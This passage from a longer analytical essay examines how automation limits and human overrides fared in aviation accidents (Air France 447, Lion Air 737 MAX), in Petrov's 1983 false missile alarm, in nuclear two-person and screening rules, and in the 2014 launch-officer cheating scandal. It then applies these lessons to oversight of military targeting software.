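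Airbus has long been more willing than Boeing to let software limit what a pilot can do. On a modern Airbus, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements and, in normal conditions, don't carry out a command that would stall the aircraft or bank it too steeply. Boeing has traditionally given the pilot final authority. On its 777, the controls get heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it.

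The Airbus limits depend on good data. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigators, the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer protections. The new mode had no stall protection, according to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*. One of the pilots acknowledged the switch aloud.

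The pilot flying then raised the nose steeply, apparently without meaning to, while trying to level the wings. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

The crew's skill failed on Air France Flight 447. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure or had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Other crews in similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings to ice and kept control. This crew would very probably have survived if they had kept the plane's pitch and engine power roughly unchanged.

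Dawn reports that the investigators also blamed the aircraft's ergonomics. The stall warning, for example, stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response. European regulators had known that the probes could ice over but hadn't required airlines to replace them.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a clear recent example of design failure. On 29 October 2018, one operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's accident investigation committee, the KNKT, published its final report a year later. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software used one sensor at a time, and on this aircraft that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain corrected it more than 20 times before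 the crew lost control.

Formally, the pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor it used. But Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and pulling back on the control column, which stops other automatic trim on a 737, didn't stop MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

The aircraft's flight the night before the accident is an unusually good comparison, because a different crew faced the same fault. They had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, used the switches and landed safely. So a different crew changed the result, even though the design was plainly at fault. They then left the most important details out of the aircraft's log, and the airline let it fly again.

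Better pilots are still not the main remedy. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157 people, after its crew had used the switches but couldn't regain control. Before the aircraft returned to service, American regulators required the software to compare two sensors and limited how far it could push the nose down. They also required simulator training for pilots.

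These accidents don't establish whether limits or overrides are better. The French crew had lost the limit that would have protected them, and the Indonesian crew had an override for a system they didn't know about. A hard limit can also act on false data, as it did in 2008, when a faulty data unit caused the protections on a Qantas A330 to force the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Limits depend on reliable sensors, and overrides depend on a pilot who understands what the machine is doing and has time to respond.

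### Petrov's warning

In a bunker south of Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov supervised the Soviet satellites that watched for missile launches. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were already very bad, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier.

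Petrov told his superiors that the warning was false. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he didn't trust the new system. Ground radars had detected nothing, though they could only have picked up missiles several minutes after launch. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket engines.

By his own account, his instructions were to report any missile launch up the chain of command. He had no authority to order a counterattack. He told the BBC in 2013 that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting. Popular versions in which he disobeys an order to fire are therefore wrong. He made the report his job required, but he reported a malfunction when the screen showed an attack.

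Accounts differ on how much Petrov's decision not to confirm the attack mattered. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that one person could not have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several sources. By some accounts the warning also went automatically to the headquarters above him. But the leaders would have had only minutes to decide, and a duty officer's word might have carried great weight. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack. Petrov thought a colleague with a more military education might have confirmed it. He also said his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not keeping up the log during the alarm.

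The odds favored Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a surprise attack happens on one night in a million and that the system gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. Even if the system never misses an attack, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. An attack with just five missiles is even less likely. Petrov admitted that he had been far from certain, but he had good reasons to doubt the alarm, based on knowledge that the satellites didn't provide.

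### Two keys

Under the two-person rule in American nuclear forces, anyone working with a nuclear weapon must be accompanied by a second authorised person, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile's underground control centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally, officers in a second control centre must also agree before the missiles launch.

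The two-person rule is very good at stopping one disturbed or disloyal officer, but it gives much less protection against a mistake that both officers share. In August 2007 an Air Force crew in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing they were unarmed. Several people who shared that belief skipped the checks that would have revealed the warheads, and the bomber flew to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake.

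The rule also doesn't apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Launch officers check that an order is authentic but have no role in deciding whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major in training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. Its position is understandable, because deterrence is weaker if crews may refuse. But a military that selects people to carry out orders without question can't also count on them to use their own judgement, as Petrov did.

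### Screening and the 2014 exams

Staff who work with American nuclear weapons must also pass the Personnel Reliability Program. Officials examine their background and medical records and interview them. Afterwards, commanders and colleagues must report signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking, drug use or debt, and a commander can suspend someone from nuclear duty at once.

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators looking into drug use had found test answers on officers' phones. The number of officers under suspicion rose to 92, about half of the launch officers at the base. Some hadn't cheated but had known about it and kept quiet.

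Everyone involved had passed the screening, which was designed to find unstable or disloyal people. An ambitious officer who shares answers with friends may look like neither. The programme also relied on colleagues to report bad behaviour, which doesn't work when the behaviour is normal in the group. The two-person rule has the same weakness, because the second officer is a safeguard only if they are willing to object to the first.

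The tests failed because commanders used perfect scores to choose officers for promotion, even though the pass mark was 90 percent. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, concluded that officers had cheated mainly to get 100 percent, since they could have passed without help. Her conclusion fits the results of a supervised retest, which about 95 percent of launch officers passed.

Most of the officers knew the material, so recruiting people with higher aptitude would have done little good. Changing what was rewarded was more promising. The Air Force made the tests pass or fail and removed nine commanders. Screening and testing had both failed because they produced excellent records, which leaders took as evidence that the force was healthy.

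The scandal doesn't show that a real launch would have gone wrong. Nobody has had to carry out a launch order, so tests are almost the only measure of performance. This makes honest testing more valuable, but it also tempts organisations to manipulate the scores.

### What transfers to targeting

| | Airlines | Nuclear crews | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real decisions | Frequent | Almost none | Frequent in war |
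| News of a mistake | Usually quick | Mostly from exercises | Often slow or absent |
| Investigation | Independent and public | Mostly internal | Mostly internal |
| Opponent who tries to deceive | Rarely | Possible | Yes |
| Who suffers | Crew and passengers | Potentially everyone | Mostly people outside the force |

Individual airline pilots get less feedback on rare events than the table suggests. The European radar study recorded 1,256 first advisories in its nine million flight hours, or about one in every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would therefore get one about once a decade, too rarely for the practice that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. Airlines make up for this by using simulators and pooling the records of thousands of flights. A targeting force could do the same with its strikes, including the ones it called off. But while radar records an aircraft's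 path whether or not the pilot reports a mistake, a strike record may never include who was in the building unless the force pays someone to find out.

The rule that TCAS prevails over the controller transfers only to some weapons. Two aircraft on a collision course cannot safely wait, and neither can a ship with a missile seconds away. In those cases it makes sense to decide beforehand which instruction prevails, and to practise handling conflicting instructions, which neither crew over Überlingen had done. A force planning to strike a building can usually wait, so the better rule there is to stop the attack whenever a person and the software seriously disagree, whichever of them favours it, until someone has checked.

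Hard limits like those of Airbus could also help. A platform could block any strike on a protected site unless a senior officer removed the block. The block would have been no use at Minab if the school was missing from the list of protected sites, just as the Airbus limit was no use without airspeed data. The platform should therefore show clearly when it can't apply a protection, for example because its newest photograph is three years old. Operators also need practice working without the protection, or they will be as unprepared as the Air France crew.

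A second person is most useful against misuse. Talon Anvil would have found it much harder to abuse the self-defence label if each use had required agreement from an officer outside the cell. To catch a shared mistake, like the one with the cruise missiles, the second person also needs different evidence and a career that doesn't depend on the first person's approval.

Petrov is a poor model for most targeting. He faced a warning that was almost certain to be false, so doubt was the right starting point. If 90 percent of the entries on a target list are correct, an operator who doubts them all equally will reject many real threats. His example is still useful because he knew how his system could fail. The Army hadn't told Patriot crews about a similar weakness in their system.

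Armed forces can copy aviation only so far, because they face an enemy. Pilots don't disguise their aircraft to fool the collision-avoidance system TCAS, and ICAO can publish its rules without helping anyone cause a collision. An army that published exactly what leads its software to flag a van as suspicious would show attackers what to avoid. But many targeting errors involve no deception. No Iranian deception is known to have caused the mislabelling of the school in Minab, and an outside body could investigate an outdated record much as it would investigate a faulty sensor.

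Such a body would need powers that military investigators seldom have in practice, including access to the logs and the right to publish. It would also need honest answers. The German investigators' legal purpose was to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. They questioned the Zurich controller four times, and he answered everything. Operators might speak as freely under a similar arrangement, but the victims of a strike also have a claim to know whether anyone committed a crime. A state could keep the safety investigation separate from the criminal one, as many countries do after air accidents, so that speaking candidly to safety investigators doesn't give operators immunity from prosecution.
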